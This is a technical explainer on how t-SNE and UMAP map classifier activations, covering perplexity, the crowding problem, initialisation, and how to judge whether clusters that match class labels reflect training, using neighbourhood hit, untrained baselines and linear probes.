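Suppose image A has just two neighbours, B at a squared distance of 1 and C at a squared distance of 4. With a width of 1, B's weight is $e^{-1/2} = 0.607$ and C's is $e^{-4/2} = 0.135$. Dividing each by their sum, 0.742, gives probabilities of 0.82 for B and 0.18 for C, so C is less than a quarter as likely to be picked as B, although it is twice as far away.

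### How perplexity sets the width

The right width depends on how crowded the activations are around an image. A width that takes in 30 neighbours in a dense region might take in none in a sparse one. t-SNE therefore gives every image its own width, and the user controls all the widths through one setting, the perplexity:

$$\text{Perp}_i = 2^{H_i}, \qquad H_i = -\sum_j p_{j|i}\log_2 p_{j|i}$$

$H_i$ is the entropy of the probabilities, which measures how evenly they are spread. If $k$ neighbours are equally likely and all others have probability zero, the entropy is $\log_2 k$ and the perplexity is $k$. This is why van der Maaten and Hinton describe perplexity as a smooth measure of the effective number of neighbours. In the example, the entropy is 0.685 and the perplexity is $2^{0.685}$, or about 1.6. A has two neighbours, but C is so much less likely than B that it counts as only part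 of a neighbour.

| Width for A | Probability of B | Probability of C | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.998 | 0.002 | 1.02 |
| 1 | 0.82 | 0.18 | 1.61 |
| 2 | 0.59 | 0.41 | 1.97 |

Perplexity always rises with the width, so the software can find the right width by repeatedly halving the range it searches. If the user asks for a perplexity of 1.5, a width of 1 is too large and 0.5 is too small. The midpoint, 0.75, gives a perplexity of 1.27, which is still too small, so the next width it tries is 0.875. A few more steps lead to a width of 0.91. The software does this separately for every image.

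Because of this search, the probabilities don't record how spread out a neighbourhood is. If B and C were ten times further from A, the search would settle on a width ten times larger and the probabilities would be the same. In *How to Use t-SNE Effectively*, Wattenberg, Viégas and Johnson (2016) mapped two clusters, one ten times as spread out as the other, and they came out about the same size. So equal areas on a map for "tabby cat" and "pizza" are not evidence that the two classes are equally varied in the layer. Adding a constant to all the squared distances also leaves the probabilities unchanged. In *t-SNE Exaggerates Clusters, Provably*, Bergam, Snoeck and Verma (2025) showed that this is one way a map can show gaps that the activations barely have.

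Typical perplexities lie between 5 and 50, and most software defaults to 30. Van der Maaten and Hinton used 40 and called the results fairly robust to the choice. Wattenberg and colleagues found cases where it mattered more. With two well-separated clusters, every perplexity from 5 to 50 showed both, though in different shapes, while a perplexity of 2 broke them into small clumps. They also tried three clusters of 50 points each, two close together and the third much farther away. A perplexity of 50 showed the unequal distances, but lower values made the clusters look equidistant. With 200 points in each cluster, none of the perplexities they tried gave a good result.

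When mapping activations, it helps to compare the perplexity with the number of images per class. With 20 images per class and a perplexity of 30, an image has only 19 possible neighbours of its own class, so t-SNE has to assign a substantial part of the image's neighbour probability to other classes, however well the network separates them.

### Making the probabilities symmetric

So far, A's probability of drawing C need not equal C's probability of drawing A. Suppose the three images lie on a line in activation space, with A at 0, B at 1 and C at −2. C's nearest neighbour is A, but A's nearest neighbour is B. At a perplexity of 1.61, C draws A with probability 0.82, while A draws C with probability 0.18. The method averages the two directions and divides by the number of images $n$:

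$$p_{ij} = \frac{p_{j|i} + p_{i|j}}{2n}$$

For the three images, this gives 0.273 for the pair A and B, 0.167 for A and C, and 0.061 for B and C. The values add up to one when each pair is counted in both orders.

Using one width for the whole table would be a simpler way to get symmetric values, but van der Maaten and Hinton rejected it because of outliers. An image far from all others would have tiny values for every pair, so its position on the map would hardly affect the result and it could end up almost anywhere. With the averaged version, the values for each image add up to more than $1/(2n)$, so every image noticeably affects the layout.

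### Similarities on the map and the crowding problem

The second set of similarities describes the dots. If $y_i$ is the position of image $i$ on the map, then

$$q_{ij} = \frac{w_{ij}}{Z}, \qquad w_{ij} = \frac{1}{1 + \lVert y_i - y_j\rVert^2}, \qquad Z = \sum_{k \neq l} w_{kl}$$

The curve $1/(1+d^2)$ comes from Student's t-distribution with one degree of freedom, which gives t-SNE its "t". SNE used a Gaussian both in the original space and on the map. t-SNE replaces the one on the map because a plane has too little room, which van der Maaten and Hinton call the crowding problem.

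In ten dimensions, 11 points can all be equally far from one another, but in a plane only three can. Volume also grows faster in ten dimensions, where doubling a ball's radius multiplies its volume by $2^{10} = 1{,}024$, while doubling a circle's radius multiplies its area by only 4. If images are spread evenly around image $i$ in ten dimensions, there are about a thousand at a moderate distance for every one nearby. A map that shows the near ones accurately has no space for the rest at their proper distance, so they end up much too far out. In SNE, each of these displaced dots then pulls very slightly on dot $i$. Together, the many small pulls draw the dots towards the centre of the map and prevent gaps from forming between natural clusters.

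The t-distribution has a heavy tail, meaning it falls off slowly at large distances. The table shows how far apart two dots must be for their similarity to drop to a given fraction of its maximum.

| Fraction of maximum similarity | Distance with SNE's Gaussian | Distance with the t-distribution |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.83 | 1.0 |
| 0.1 | 1.5 | 3.0 |
| 0.01 | 2.1 | 9.9 |
| 0.0001 | 3.0 | 100 |

Close neighbours sit about as far apart under the t-distribution as under a Gaussian, but moderately dissimilar images can sit several times further apart without penalty, which makes room on the map. But Lambert, Couplet and colleagues (2024) point out in *FUnc-SNE* that this stretching also widens the spaces between clusters and tends to break up continuous shapes "like dry soil".

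### The loss, and the forces on each dot

The mismatch between the two sets of similarities is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how far one probability distribution is from another:

$$L = \sum_{i \neq j} p_{ij}\log\frac{p_{ij}}{q_{ij}}$$

This loss is zero only if every $q_{ij}$ equals its $p_{ij}$. It penalises separating close neighbours much more than placing dissimilar images close together. Suppose a pair of close neighbours has $p = 0.1$, but the map places them too far apart, with $q = 0.01$. Using natural logarithms, this pair adds $0.1 \times \log 10 = 0.23$ to the loss. If a distant pair with $p = 0.01$ sits too close together, with $q = 0.1$, the pair's own term is −0.023. This mistake raises the loss only indirectly. All the $q$ values have to add up to one, so making one too large leaves less for other pairs, which increases their terms.

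To reduce the loss, the software needs its gradient, the direction in which moving a dot would increase the loss fastest. The calculation is short. Leaving out the part that doesn't depend on the map, the loss is

$$-\sum_{i\neq j} p_{ij}\log w_{ij} + \log Z$$

The derivative of $w_{ij}$ with respect to $y_i$ is $-2w_{ij}^2(y_i - y_j)$. Each pair appears twice in the sums, so

$$\frac{\partial L}{\partial y_i} = 4\sum_j p_{ij}w_{ij}(y_i - y_j) \; - \; 4\sum_j q_{ij}w_{ij}(y_i - y_j)$$

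The software moves each dot a small step in the opposite direction. The first sum then pulls dot $i$ towards the dots of its neighbours, and the second pushes it away from every other dot. For a single pair, the attraction is stronger than the repulsion if $p_{ij}$ is larger than $q_{ij}$, and weaker if it is smaller. The activations affect only the attraction, as Böhm, Berens and Kobak stress in *Attraction-Repulsion Spectrum in Neighbor Embeddings* (2020). The repulsion depends solely on where the dots are at that moment.

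In the example with three images, suppose all the dots start very close together. Every $w$ is then about 1, and every $q$ is 1/6, or 0.167. A and B have $p = 0.273$, so they attract each other. B and C have $p = 0.061$, so they repel. A and C have $p = 0.167$, so they do neither at first. One layout with zero loss puts A and B 2.0 apart, A and C 2.7 apart, and B and C 4.6 apart. In the activations, C was twice as far from A as B was. On this map it is only about 1.3 times as far, even though the loss is zero.

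A thousand images can't be placed in a plane so that every pair matches its probability, so the final layout is a compromise at which the forces on each dot balance. Böhm and colleagues replaced the exact probabilities with a yes or no, depending on whether either image of a pair was among the other's 15 nearest neighbours. On MNIST, a collection of 70,000 handwritten digits, the resulting map was almost identical to the standard one. To a good approximation, then, a t-SNE map shows which images are near each other in the layer, but little about how near they are.

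### Early exaggeration and starting positions

Simply moving the dots downhill works badly, because once clusters have formed, a dot on the wrong side of the map has to cross other clusters, which repel it, to reach its neighbours. Van der Maaten and Hinton therefore multiplied all the $p_{ij}$ by 4 for the first 50 of 1,000 steps, which they called early exaggeration. The $q_{ij}$ still add up to one, so almost all of them are too small to match the enlarged $p_{ij}$, and attraction dominates. In the three-image example, even B and C would attract each other at first, because $4 \times 0.061$ is about 0.24, which is more than 0.167. With real data, neighbours contract into tight clumps with empty space between them, so whole clumps can move past one another before the factor returns to 1. Current software typically multiplies by 12 for 250 steps.

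The map also depends on where the dots start. The original method placed them at random in a tiny cloud around the centre. The alternative is to start from a PCA map, shrunk to a similarly tiny size so that the dots can still rearrange freely. Kobak and Linderman (2021), in *Initialization is critical for preserving global data structure in both t-SNE and UMAP*, illustrated the difference with 7,000 points on a slightly noisy circle. t-SNE drew a knot when it started from random positions and a circle when it started from PCA. The forces pull only close neighbours together, so they have little influence on the overall arrangement, much of which is left over from the start.

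They then measured the effect on three biological datasets of 320,000 to 820,000 cells each. One score was the correlation between distances in the data and distances on the map. The other measured whether the large-scale layout is repeatable. It was the correlation between dots' coordinates on a map of all the cells and their coordinates on maps of random subsets.

| t-SNE start | Distances kept, three datasets | Layout repeated, three datasets |
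|---|---|---|
| Random | 0.32, 0.36, 0.18 | 0.29, 0.33, 0.06 |
| PCA | 0.59, 0.66, 0.28 | 0.95, 0.98, 0.92 |

Starting from PCA makes t-SNE much more repeatable and takes almost no extra computation, so it is the sensible default for activations too. In a layer close to neural collapse, however, the choice of the first two components is nearly arbitrary, and a PCA start passes the resulting arrangement of the classes on to t-SNE. Getting the same map on every run therefore isn't evidence that the arrangement means anything.

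### PCA as a first step, and faster versions

Many people also use PCA before t-SNE, reducing the activation table to about 50 principal components and running t-SNE on those instead of the original columns. Van der Maaten and Hinton kept 30 to speed up the distance calculations and suppress some noise, and thought this didn't severely distort the distances. The step saves an enormous amount of computation for a flattened convolutional layer with 200,704 columns, but only a modest amount for a penultimate layer with 512, where skipping it is quite feasible.

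de Bodt and colleagues warn that this reduction can change the map, especially if it discards much of the variance. In two of their own biological examples, 50 components kept only about 60% of it. The geometry of neural collapse gives a rough idea of the risk for a classifier. Ten fully collapsed classes span nine dimensions, so 50 components lose nothing. A hundred collapsed classes span 99 dimensions of equal variance, and 50 components keep 50/99 of the variance, or about half. Two classes that differ mostly in the discarded half would reach t-SNE looking like one class. With many classes, it is worth checking the explained variance of the components kept, or running t-SNE once on the full vectors to compare.

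The other practical obstacle is the number of pairs. The original algorithm computes a force for each pair of dots at every step, and 10,000 images make about 50 million pairs. That was roughly the limit in 2008. Later versions save work on both kinds of force:

- For attraction, they consider only each image's nearest neighbours, usually three times the perplexity, so 90 neighbours at the default setting. The bell curve makes the rest negligible anyway.
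- Repulsion is harder, because the heavy tail gives it a long range. Barnes–Hut t-SNE, from 2014, borrows a method from astronomy and treats a distant group of dots as a single heavy one. FIt-SNE, from 2019, estimates the total repulsion by interpolation.

According to de Bodt and colleagues, current software easily handles tens of millions of points. Lambert and colleagues note that these two fast versions only work for maps of two or three dimensions, but that restriction hardly matters for drawing pictures.

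### What follows from the design

The loss depends only on distances between dots, so rotating or flipping the whole map doesn't change it. The horizontal and vertical axes therefore have no meaning, unlike the components of a PCA map, which a reader can trace back to particular neurons. De Bodt and colleagues recommend leaving out the tick marks and labels such as "t-SNE 1". The formulas don't use class labels, so you can recolour a map by predicted class or by photographer without running t-SNE again.

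The loss has many local minima, layouts that no small movement can improve but that aren't the best possible, so two runs from different random starts can end in different layouts. How much this matters depends on the data. Wattenberg and colleagues ran t-SNE five times on a trefoil knot, a closed loop that winds through itself in three dimensions. At a perplexity of 2, two runs produced a circle, and three broke the loop in different places. At a perplexity of 50, all five runs agreed apart from rotations and reflections. Van der Maaten and Hinton found that the quality of the result varied little from run to run. They saw little harm in making several maps and keeping the best, since the aim is to see structure in the given data, not to predict anything. That is reasonable if "best" means the lowest loss at a fixed perplexity, but not if it means the most attractive clusters.

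A new image has no place on a finished map, because t-SNE stores only the positions of the images it was given. There are three common ways round this:

- Add the image to the table and run t-SNE again, which may move every other dot.
- Hold the old dots fixed and let only the new one move to where its own forces balance.
- Train a neural network to predict map positions from activation vectors, an approach called parametric t-SNE.

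The second way always gives a picture a position, even one unlike anything on the map. The simplest method for comparing training and test images is to put both into one table and run t-SNE once, though each set then affects the other's positions.

Despite these limits, t-SNE clearly improved on competing methods in 2008. Van der Maaten and Hinton used it to separate the ten digits almost perfectly in 6,000 MNIST images, working directly from the pixels, while three older methods left large overlaps. When they applied it to photographs of 20 objects, each taken from 72 angles, many of the objects appeared as closed loops, with the photographs arranged by viewing angle. They expected t-SNE to work less well on data that vary in very many ways, because straight-line distances between raw inputs then become a poor guide to similarity. For such data, they suggested running t-SNE on the features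 learned by a deep neural network instead. Maps of hidden activations use this approach, although van der Maaten and Hinton had in mind a network trained to compress its inputs, not a classifier.

### UMAP, a close relative

The main alternative to t-SNE is UMAP (uniform manifold approximation and projection), which McInnes, Healy and Melville introduced in 2018. Its maps usually have tighter clusters than t-SNE's, with more white space between them. Many users attributed this to UMAP's different mathematical justification and loss.

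Böhm and colleagues showed that the cause is a shortcut called negative sampling. To save time, UMAP doesn't compute the repulsion between all pairs of dots. Each time it applies an attraction to a dot, it picks five other dots at random and applies only their repulsion, which greatly weakens the total repulsion. When the researchers increased the number of random dots, the maps expanded and the white space shrank. When they also reduced the strength of each repulsion in proportion, the map didn't change. They also wrote a version of UMAP that computed every repulsion, as its stated loss requires, and it gave much worse maps.

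UMAP thus produces maps very similar to those of t-SNE with stronger attraction, when early exaggeration never ends and the factor stays at about 4. Böhm and colleagues tested the effect of stronger attraction on an artificial chain of 20 groups in 50 dimensions, spaced so that each group barely touched the next. Standard t-SNE showed 20 separate clusters but not the chain. With a factor of 30, t-SNE recovered the chain but almost hid the groups. Stronger attraction also keeps fewer of each image's nearest neighbours close to it in the map. On MNIST, standard t-SNE kept 34% of each image's 15 nearest neighbours, compared with 12% for a factor of 4 and 6% for a factor of 30. UMAP's percentages were close to those for a factor of 4 on all nine datasets in the study.

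Islam and Fleischer (2025), in *The Shape of Attraction in UMAP*, found that UMAP's attraction can push neighbours apart. When two dots are already close, a full-sized step overshoots and leaves them further apart. UMAP avoids fuzzy clusters by shrinking its steps to zero over the run. Holding the step size constant on MNIST raised the average distance between neighbours on the map from 0.56 to 1.71. Overshooting is less of a problem for t-SNE because it multiplies each pull by the small number $p_{ij}$. A UMAP cluster therefore looks crisp partly because of the step schedule, and its crispness is weak evidence of how compact the activations are.

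UMAP's reputation for preserving the overall layout better than t-SNE also comes from the choice of starting layout. UMAP's software started from an informative layout by default, while the t-SNE software in the best-known comparison started at random. Kobak and Linderman tested both methods with both kinds of start. With random starts, UMAP reproduced its large-scale layout as poorly as t-SNE, with correlations of 0.21 to 0.24. They also think the belief that UMAP is much faster is out of date.

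### Keeping neighbours or keeping distances

De Bodt and colleagues measured what PCA, t-SNE and UMAP each lose when they reduce high-dimensional data to a flat map. They computed the share of each point's ten nearest neighbours that are still among its ten nearest on the map, and the correlation between all pairwise distances in the data and those on the map. They used standard settings, which for t-SNE meant a perplexity of 30 and starting positions taken from PCA.

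| Data | Neighbours kept: PCA | t-SNE | UMAP | Distance correlation: PCA | t-SNE | UMAP |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mouse brain cells | 2% | 46% | 25% | 0.92 | 0.45 | 0.53 |
| Cells from lab-grown brain tissue | 2% | 38% | 21% | 0.88 | 0.67 | 0.64 |
| Human genomes | 4% | 20% | 14% | 0.83 | 0.68 | 0.46 |
| Wikipedia paragraphs | 0% | 26% | 8% | 0.32 | 0.27 | 0.23 |

t-SNE kept the most neighbours on all four datasets, and PCA had the highest distance correlation of the three. UMAP kept fewer neighbours than t-SNE every time and did better on distances only for the mouse cells. Even t-SNE lost more than half of the neighbours, so the dots right beside an image on the map are often not its closest matches in the data. For the two sets of cells, the scores are also somewhat flattering, because they compare the map with 50 principal components and not with the original measurements.

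None of these datasets consists of classifier activations, so the figures shouldn't be applied to them directly. The Wikipedia paragraphs are probably the nearest equivalent, since each is a vector of 768 numbers from a language model, which is also a neural network. Their first two principal components explain just 6.6% of the variance, and PCA's advantage on distances almost disappears. Two components also explain little of the variance in a layer that separates many classes evenly, so PCA's advantage may be similarly small there. For a layer with three or four classes, where two components can explain most of the variance, PCA should do much better on distances.

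## What does it mean when the clusters match the class labels?

On a map of a well-trained classifier's activations, each class often forms its own cluster. This may be because the network has learned to tell the classes apart, or because images of the same class were already similar as pixels. To distinguish between these explanations, we need to score how well the clusters match the class labels and compare that score with one from a second map.

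### Neighbourhood hit

Rauber and colleagues scored their maps by neighbourhood hit. For each point, they took the $k$ nearest points on the map and computed the share that had the same class label, then averaged these shares over all $n$ points:

$$\text{NH} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\frac{1}{k}\sum_{j\in N_k(i)}[c_j = c_i]$$

Here $N_k(i)$ is the set of nearest points to image $i$, $c_i$ is its class, and the bracket equals 1 if the two classes agree and 0 otherwise. With $k = 6$, the value they used, an image with four neighbours of its own class scores 67%. If ten equally common classes were scattered at random, the average would be about 10%. The score depends only on positions on the map, so it describes the map and not necessarily the layer. It also ignores everything beyond the six nearest points, so a class can split into several clumps and still score 100%.

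The researchers trained two small networks on each of three sets of small images with ten classes: MNIST (handwritten digits), SVHN (photographs of digits in house numbers) and CIFAR-10 (objects and animals). One network had four fully connected hidden layers of 1,000 neurons each, and the other was convolutional. They then ran t-SNE with default settings, using 2,000 test images per map.

### The untrained baseline

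A map of the raw MNIST pixels had a neighbourhood hit of 89.12%. Rauber and colleagues also mapped the last hidden layer of the plain network before training, when its weights were still random. That map scored 83.78%, a much better separation than they had expected. After 100 epochs of training, the score was 98.36%.

Two pictures of a 4 that share most of their ink produce similar weighted sums whatever the weights are, so they tend to stay neighbours from layer to layer. A map with a score of 84% and ten recognisable groups can therefore come from an untrained network with random weights. On MNIST, training adds about 15 points, and the trained network scores only 9 points higher than raw pixels.

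The baseline was very different for SVHN, where the untrained network scored 20.94% and training raised this to 67%. Street photographs vary a lot in colour, lighting and background, so two pictures with similar pixels often show different digits. Most of the grouping on the trained SVHN map must come from training, but the trained map alone could not show this.

The baseline takes little compute. The researcher creates the same architecture with fresh random weights, records the same layer for the same images, and runs t-SNE with the same settings. Networks with batch normalisation need one more step, because their stored means and variances are meaningless before training. In *Why Do Better Loss Functions Lead to Less Transferable Features?*, Kornblith, Chen and colleagues (2020) left the weights of their untrained control random but computed these statistics on the training images.

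The baseline is probably low for most current work on varied photographs. *Characterizing universal object representations across vision models* (Mahner, Lam and colleagues, 2026) compared the penultimate layers of 162 models on 22,248 photographs from 1,854 object categories. The study split each model's table of image similarities into 50 components and measured how consistently each component reappeared in the other models, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. The most widely shared component scored 0.54, while untrained networks, raw pixels and random noise scored near 0. This suggests that random weights produce little of the structure that trained models share, although the score doesn't measure class separation.

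### Neighbourhood hit compared with accuracy

The next table gives the scores for the last hidden layer after training, along with accuracy on the full test set.

| Images and network | Neighbourhood hit | Test accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| MNIST, plain | 98.36% | 98.52% |
| SVHN, plain | 67% | 77.38% |
| SVHN, convolutional | 85.02% | 93.76% |
| CIFAR-10, convolutional | 53.43% | 79.19% |

On SVHN, the network with the better-separated map was also much more accurate, but this relation did not hold between datasets. The CIFAR-10 network scored 14 points lower on neighbourhood hit than the plain SVHN network, yet was slightly more accurate. A classifier only has to put each image on the right side of a boundary, and it can do that even if half the image's neighbours on the map belong to other classes. Neighbourhood hit is therefore useful for comparing maps of the same images, but I'd be wary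 of any fixed threshold for a "good" map.

Rauber and colleagues argue that clear separation on the map implies an easy classification task, but that poor separation doesn't necessarily imply a hard one.

They also compared training images with test images. The plain SVHN network scored 71.43% on training images and 67% on test images, and the convolutional one scored 93.83% and 85.02%. They suggest that a badly separated training map may indicate a poorly trained network, and that a good training map with a poor test map may indicate overfitting, where a network fits its training images too closely to do well on new ones. But a network with a larger gap between the two scores isn't necessarily worse. The convolutional network's gap was twice as large, yet it was 16 percentage points more accurate on the test set.

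### Misplaced points and mixed zones

When the colours mostly match the clusters, the points that don't match are worth examining. On the MNIST map, many of the points surrounded by another colour were errors, often understandable ones. One was a 3 that looked much like a 5. The network had labelled it a 5, and it lay beside the cluster of 5s. On the CIFAR-10 map, a car that looked a lot like a truck sat in the middle of the trucks.

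Errors also gathered in regions of the map. Most of the misclassified CIFAR-10 images lay in a patch of mixed colours at the centre. The map for the plain SVHN network had a similar patch, even for training images. Such a patch roughly shows where the network has trouble, and looking at the images in it may show why.

The convolutional SVHN network misclassified only two of the 2,000 training images on its map. The researchers found that one of the two had the wrong label and that the network's answer was better. A list of training errors would have led them to the same image without t-SNE. The map was more useful for two images of a 7 that such a list would omit because the network classified them correctly. Both lay close to the cluster of 1s and looked like a 1. Rauber and colleagues suspected that the final step had learned to compensate for activations that resembled those of the wrong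 class, in which case the network might misclassify similar 7s outside the training set.

However, two points are weak evidence. Rauber and colleagues warn that another random start may move or remove such outliers. Before explaining an outlier, it helps to check whether it persists over several runs.

### Changes over layers and training

Training improves the separation between classes, and later layers usually separate them better than earlier ones. In the plain SVHN network, the neighbourhood hit was 52.78% in the first hidden layer and 67% in the last. Both layers have 1,000 neurons, so the difference isn't due to their size. Most of the networks in the study showed the same pattern.

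t-SNE maps are harder to compare than scores, because separate runs can put the same cluster in different places. Rauber and colleagues computed a map of the first layer and started every other layer's map from its positions. On MNIST, the clusters then stayed in roughly the same places through all four hidden layers. They mainly became tighter in later layers, and only a few images moved from one cluster to another.

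To study how the activations changed during training, they recorded the last hidden layer of the convolutional network at epochs 0, 20, 40, 60, 80 and 100, put all 12,000 activation vectors into one table, and ran t-SNE once. This put the points from every epoch on the same map, so their positions are directly comparable. Points from early epochs ended up near the centre and those from later epochs further out, although t-SNE had no information about the order of the epochs.

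Hoyt and Owen drew maps for 12 layers of their CIFAR-10 network, using the same random seed each time. In layers 14 and 18 (of 60), the points formed no separate clouds. Groups began to appear by layer 30, with a lot of overlap. Cats and dogs were still joined in layer 56, the last map before the output. The network also confused these two classes most, labelling 88 of 1,000 test images of cats as dogs and 68 of 1,000 dogs as cats.

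In the map of layer 60, all ten classes formed narrow, well-separated clusters. But layer 60 is the softmax output, so this map mainly shows the network's predictions, and a clean cluster in it doesn't guarantee that those predictions are right. Many misclassified images lay inside the cluster of a wrong class, very often near one of its tips. For example, some cats were at one end of the dog cluster, and the network had classified them as dogs with high confidence.

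A second network, a ResNet-50 trained on small pictures of clothing, separated its classes in an intuitive order. Trousers separated from the other classes by layer 17 of 177, sandals from other footwear by layer 69, and trainers from ankle boots by layer 101. T-shirts, pullovers, dresses, coats and shirts separated only around layer 173. This network's early layers already showed some groups, possibly because it started from weights trained on ImageNet, whereas the CIFAR-10 network started from random weights.

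Researchers still draw such sequences for current models. *HyperDiT* (2026), a paper on an image generator, maps ten ImageNet categories at successive depths. One set of tokens starts thoroughly mixed and ends in distinct groups. The procedure applied k-means, a clustering algorithm, before t-SNE, so some of the separation may come from that step. The change with depth is better evidence because every map used the same step.

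### Linear probes

A map offers an indirect answer to the question of whether a layer separates the classes. A more direct test is to train a small classifier on the layer. Alain and Bengio (2016), in *Understanding intermediate layers using linear classifier probes*, proposed doing this at every layer of a network. Their linear probe takes a layer's activation vector $h$ and computes class probabilities in a single step:

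$$p = \text{softmax}(Wh + b)$$

Training the probe changes only $W$ and $b$, while the network stays fixed. The probe's accuracy on held-out images shows how well flat boundaries can separate the classes in that layer.

For a ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet, the probe's error was 99% on the raw pixels, 94% after the first block, 76% after the seventh, 51% after the thirteenth and 31% after the sixteenth and last. The error falls because a linear classifier can use the class information more easily in deeper layers. The amount of information doesn't increase, since each layer is computed from the one before and can't contain more information about the class than that layer did.

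Probes need an untrained baseline too. In a small convolutional network for MNIST, Alain and Bengio found that random, untrained layers reduced the probe's error from 8% to 2%. *How Architecture and Training Affect TPC Representations Across Experiments* (2026) reported a similar effect for data from particle detectors. Probes on untrained networks did much better than a naive classifier, and how much training improved the results depended on the architecture.

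A probe can separate classes that overlap in a t-SNE map of the same layer. In Hoyt and Owen's CIFAR-10 network, the map still showed heavy overlap at layer 30, where probes had already come close to their final test accuracy. Suppose a layer has 101 neurons. The first outputs +1 for every cat and −1 for every dog, and the other 100 vary independently of the class, each following a bell curve with a variance of 1. A probe can classify every image correctly from the first neuron. But the squared distance averages 200 between two cats and 204 between a cat and a dog. Since these squared distances have a standard deviation of about 28, the extra 4 hardly affects which images are nearest. A t-SNE map, which depends on near neighbours, would mix the cats and dogs almost completely.

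Clusters can also match the class labels when a linear probe does poorly. If three tight clusters lie along a line, with class A at both ends and class B in the middle, the map would show them cleanly with a neighbourhood hit of 100%. But a linear probe for two classes has only one boundary, so it must get at least one cluster wrong. *When Does Self-Supervised Learning Transfer to Time-Series Tasks?* (2026) reports this kind of disagreement for recordings of gestures. One model, trained without labels, produced compact, well-separated t-SNE clusters but had low probe accuracy. The paper attributes this to class structure that was present but not linearly accessible, which fits with the model's recovery once the whole network was trained further on the task.

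*An unsupervised tour through the hidden pathways of deep neural networks* (2025) points out that once a probe's accuracy reaches its ceiling, it can't reveal differences between the later layers. Those layers may still group images differently, which a map or a cluster analysis can show. But a probe is better for testing whether a layer's activations allow the classes to be told apart.

### Are tighter clusters better?

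It seems natural to prefer the network whose clusters are tighter. Research on label smoothing gave an early reason to doubt this. In ordinary training, the target for an image is 1 for the correct class and 0 for the rest. Label smoothing moves a small share $\alpha$ of the target to all $K$ classes equally:

$$t_k' = (1-\alpha)\,t_k + \frac{\alpha}{K}$$

With ten classes and $\alpha = 0.1$, the correct class gets a target of 0.91 and each other class gets 0.01, which discourages extreme confidence.

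In *When Does Label Smoothing Help?*, Müller, Kornblith and Hinton (2019) compared the penultimate layers of networks trained with and without label smoothing. They picked three classes, found the plane through those classes' weight vectors in the final layer, and projected the images' activations onto it. They didn't use t-SNE, which adjusts for how spread out each neighbourhood is and might have hidden the effect they were looking for. The training images formed broad clusters without smoothing, and much tighter ones at the corners of a regular triangle with it. Yet accuracy hardly changed. On CIFAR-10 it was 86.8% without smoothing and 86.7% with it, and on ImageNet it was 80.9% for both.

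The networks with tighter clusters were worse teachers in distillation, where a large "teacher" network's output probabilities serve as training targets for a smaller "student". On MNIST, a teacher trained with dropout had an error of 0.67%, and its student had an error of 0.74%. A teacher trained with label smoothing was slightly better, at 0.59%, but its student had an error of 0.91%.

Müller and colleagues attributed this to a loss of information within each class. In a broad cluster, one poodle may lie a little closer to the tench (a fish) than another, and the student can learn from such differences. In the tight clusters, all poodles were about equally far from the tench. But smoothing also brought the networks' confidence closer to their actual accuracy.

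Their conclusion about distillation is disputed. *Is Label Smoothing Truly Incompatible with Knowledge Distillation* (2021) reproduced the maps but argued that smoothing also moves similar classes further apart, which makes them easier to distinguish. *Revisiting Label Smoothing and Knowledge Distillation Compatibility* (2022) tried to reconcile the two positions by tracing the harm to distillation at high temperatures, which even out the teacher's probabilities. With a smoothed teacher, a high temperature spread the student's activations towards similar classes. The tightness of the clusters is therefore a poor guide to whether a teacher is good or bad.

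There is stronger evidence about transfer, where a network trained on one set of classes supplies activations for classifying another. Kornblith and colleagues trained ResNet-50 networks on ImageNet with nine loss functions, eight networks for each. They measured class separation in the penultimate layer from cosine distances (one minus the cosine of the angle between two activation vectors):

$$R^2 = 1 - \frac{\bar d_{\text{within}}}{\bar d_{\text{total}}}$$

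The numerator is the average distance between images of the same class, and the denominator is the average distance over all pairs of images. If every class shrinks to a point, $R^2$ is 1. They then trained linear classifiers on the fixed activations for eight other image collections. The last column of the table gives the results for one of these, a set of photographs of car models.

| Loss function | ImageNet accuracy | Class separation | Accuracy on car models |
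|---|---|---|---|
| Standard softmax loss | 77.0% | 0.349 | 60.3% |
| Label smoothing | 77.6% | 0.420 | 54.8% |
| Cosine softmax | 77.9% | 0.641 | 36.7% |
| Squared error | 77.2% | 0.845 | 15.3% |

Across all nine losses, the rank correlation between class separation and average transfer accuracy was −0.93. The losses differ in many ways, so the researchers also varied only the temperature of the cosine softmax loss. Raising it from 0.04 to 0.08 left ImageNet accuracy at 77.6%, but class separation rose from 0.562 to 0.770 and accuracy at classifying car models fell from 45.1% to 25.7%. A network with better-separated clusters can therefore be as accurate as another on the task it was trained for and far less accurate on a new one.

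A plausible reason is that differences between cars of the same ImageNet class don't help with ImageNet classification but are essential for identifying a car's model. But networks with more class separation did better when a new classifier had to relearn the ImageNet classes from 40,000 images. The harm also nearly disappeared when the whole network was trained on each new task, with average accuracy between 85.1% and 86.4% for every loss function.

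Tight clusters are also useful for detecting out-of-distribution images. Harun, Gallardo and Kanan (2025), in *Controlling Neural Collapse Enhances Out-of-Distribution Detection and Transfer Learning*, built networks with a loosely clustered layer followed by a tightly clustered one. In a VGG network trained on 100 ImageNet classes, probes for classes from eight other datasets had an average error of 41.9% on the loose layer and 66.4% on the tight one. For detection, they set a threshold that accepted 95% of familiar images. With the loose layer, 87.6% of unfamiliar images also passed, compared with 65.1% for the tight layer. In UMAP maps, the tight layer's clusters were much more compact. Whether a map with looser or tighter clusters is better depends on what the activations are used for.

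*How Classifier Features Transfer to Downstream* (Yoo, Lee and colleagues, 2026) offers a theory of when classes absent from training will form clusters, based on a two-layer network after a single training step. In this model, an unseen class forms a tighter cluster the more it resembles the training classes. Two unseen classes separate if the network assigns them to different training classes, and tend to merge if it assigns them to the same one. The network is very simplified, but in most of the paper's experiments on real image collections, unseen classes also clustered better when they came from the same domain as the training classes. Adding unrelated training classes didn't help.

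### Models trained without labels

A classifier is trained to separate the labelled classes, so matching clusters are partly to be expected. They are more surprising in a model that never received labels, such as DINOv3, a vision transformer that Meta trained on images alone. Researchers now often use its activations without further training.

Markoff, Bengtson and Ørsted (2026), in *Vision Transformers for Zero-Shot Clustering of Animal Images*, tested how well clusters match species in wildlife camera photographs cropped to the animal. Each run used 30 species of mammals and 30 of birds, with 200 images per species. They drew a t-SNE map for each group and divided it with a clustering algorithm, without specifying the number of species. They scored the result with the V-measure, which runs from 0 to 1 and is high only if each cluster contains one species and each species stays in one cluster.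 DINOv3 reached 0.943. If a person gave each cluster a single species name, 94.6% of the clustered images would be named correctly.

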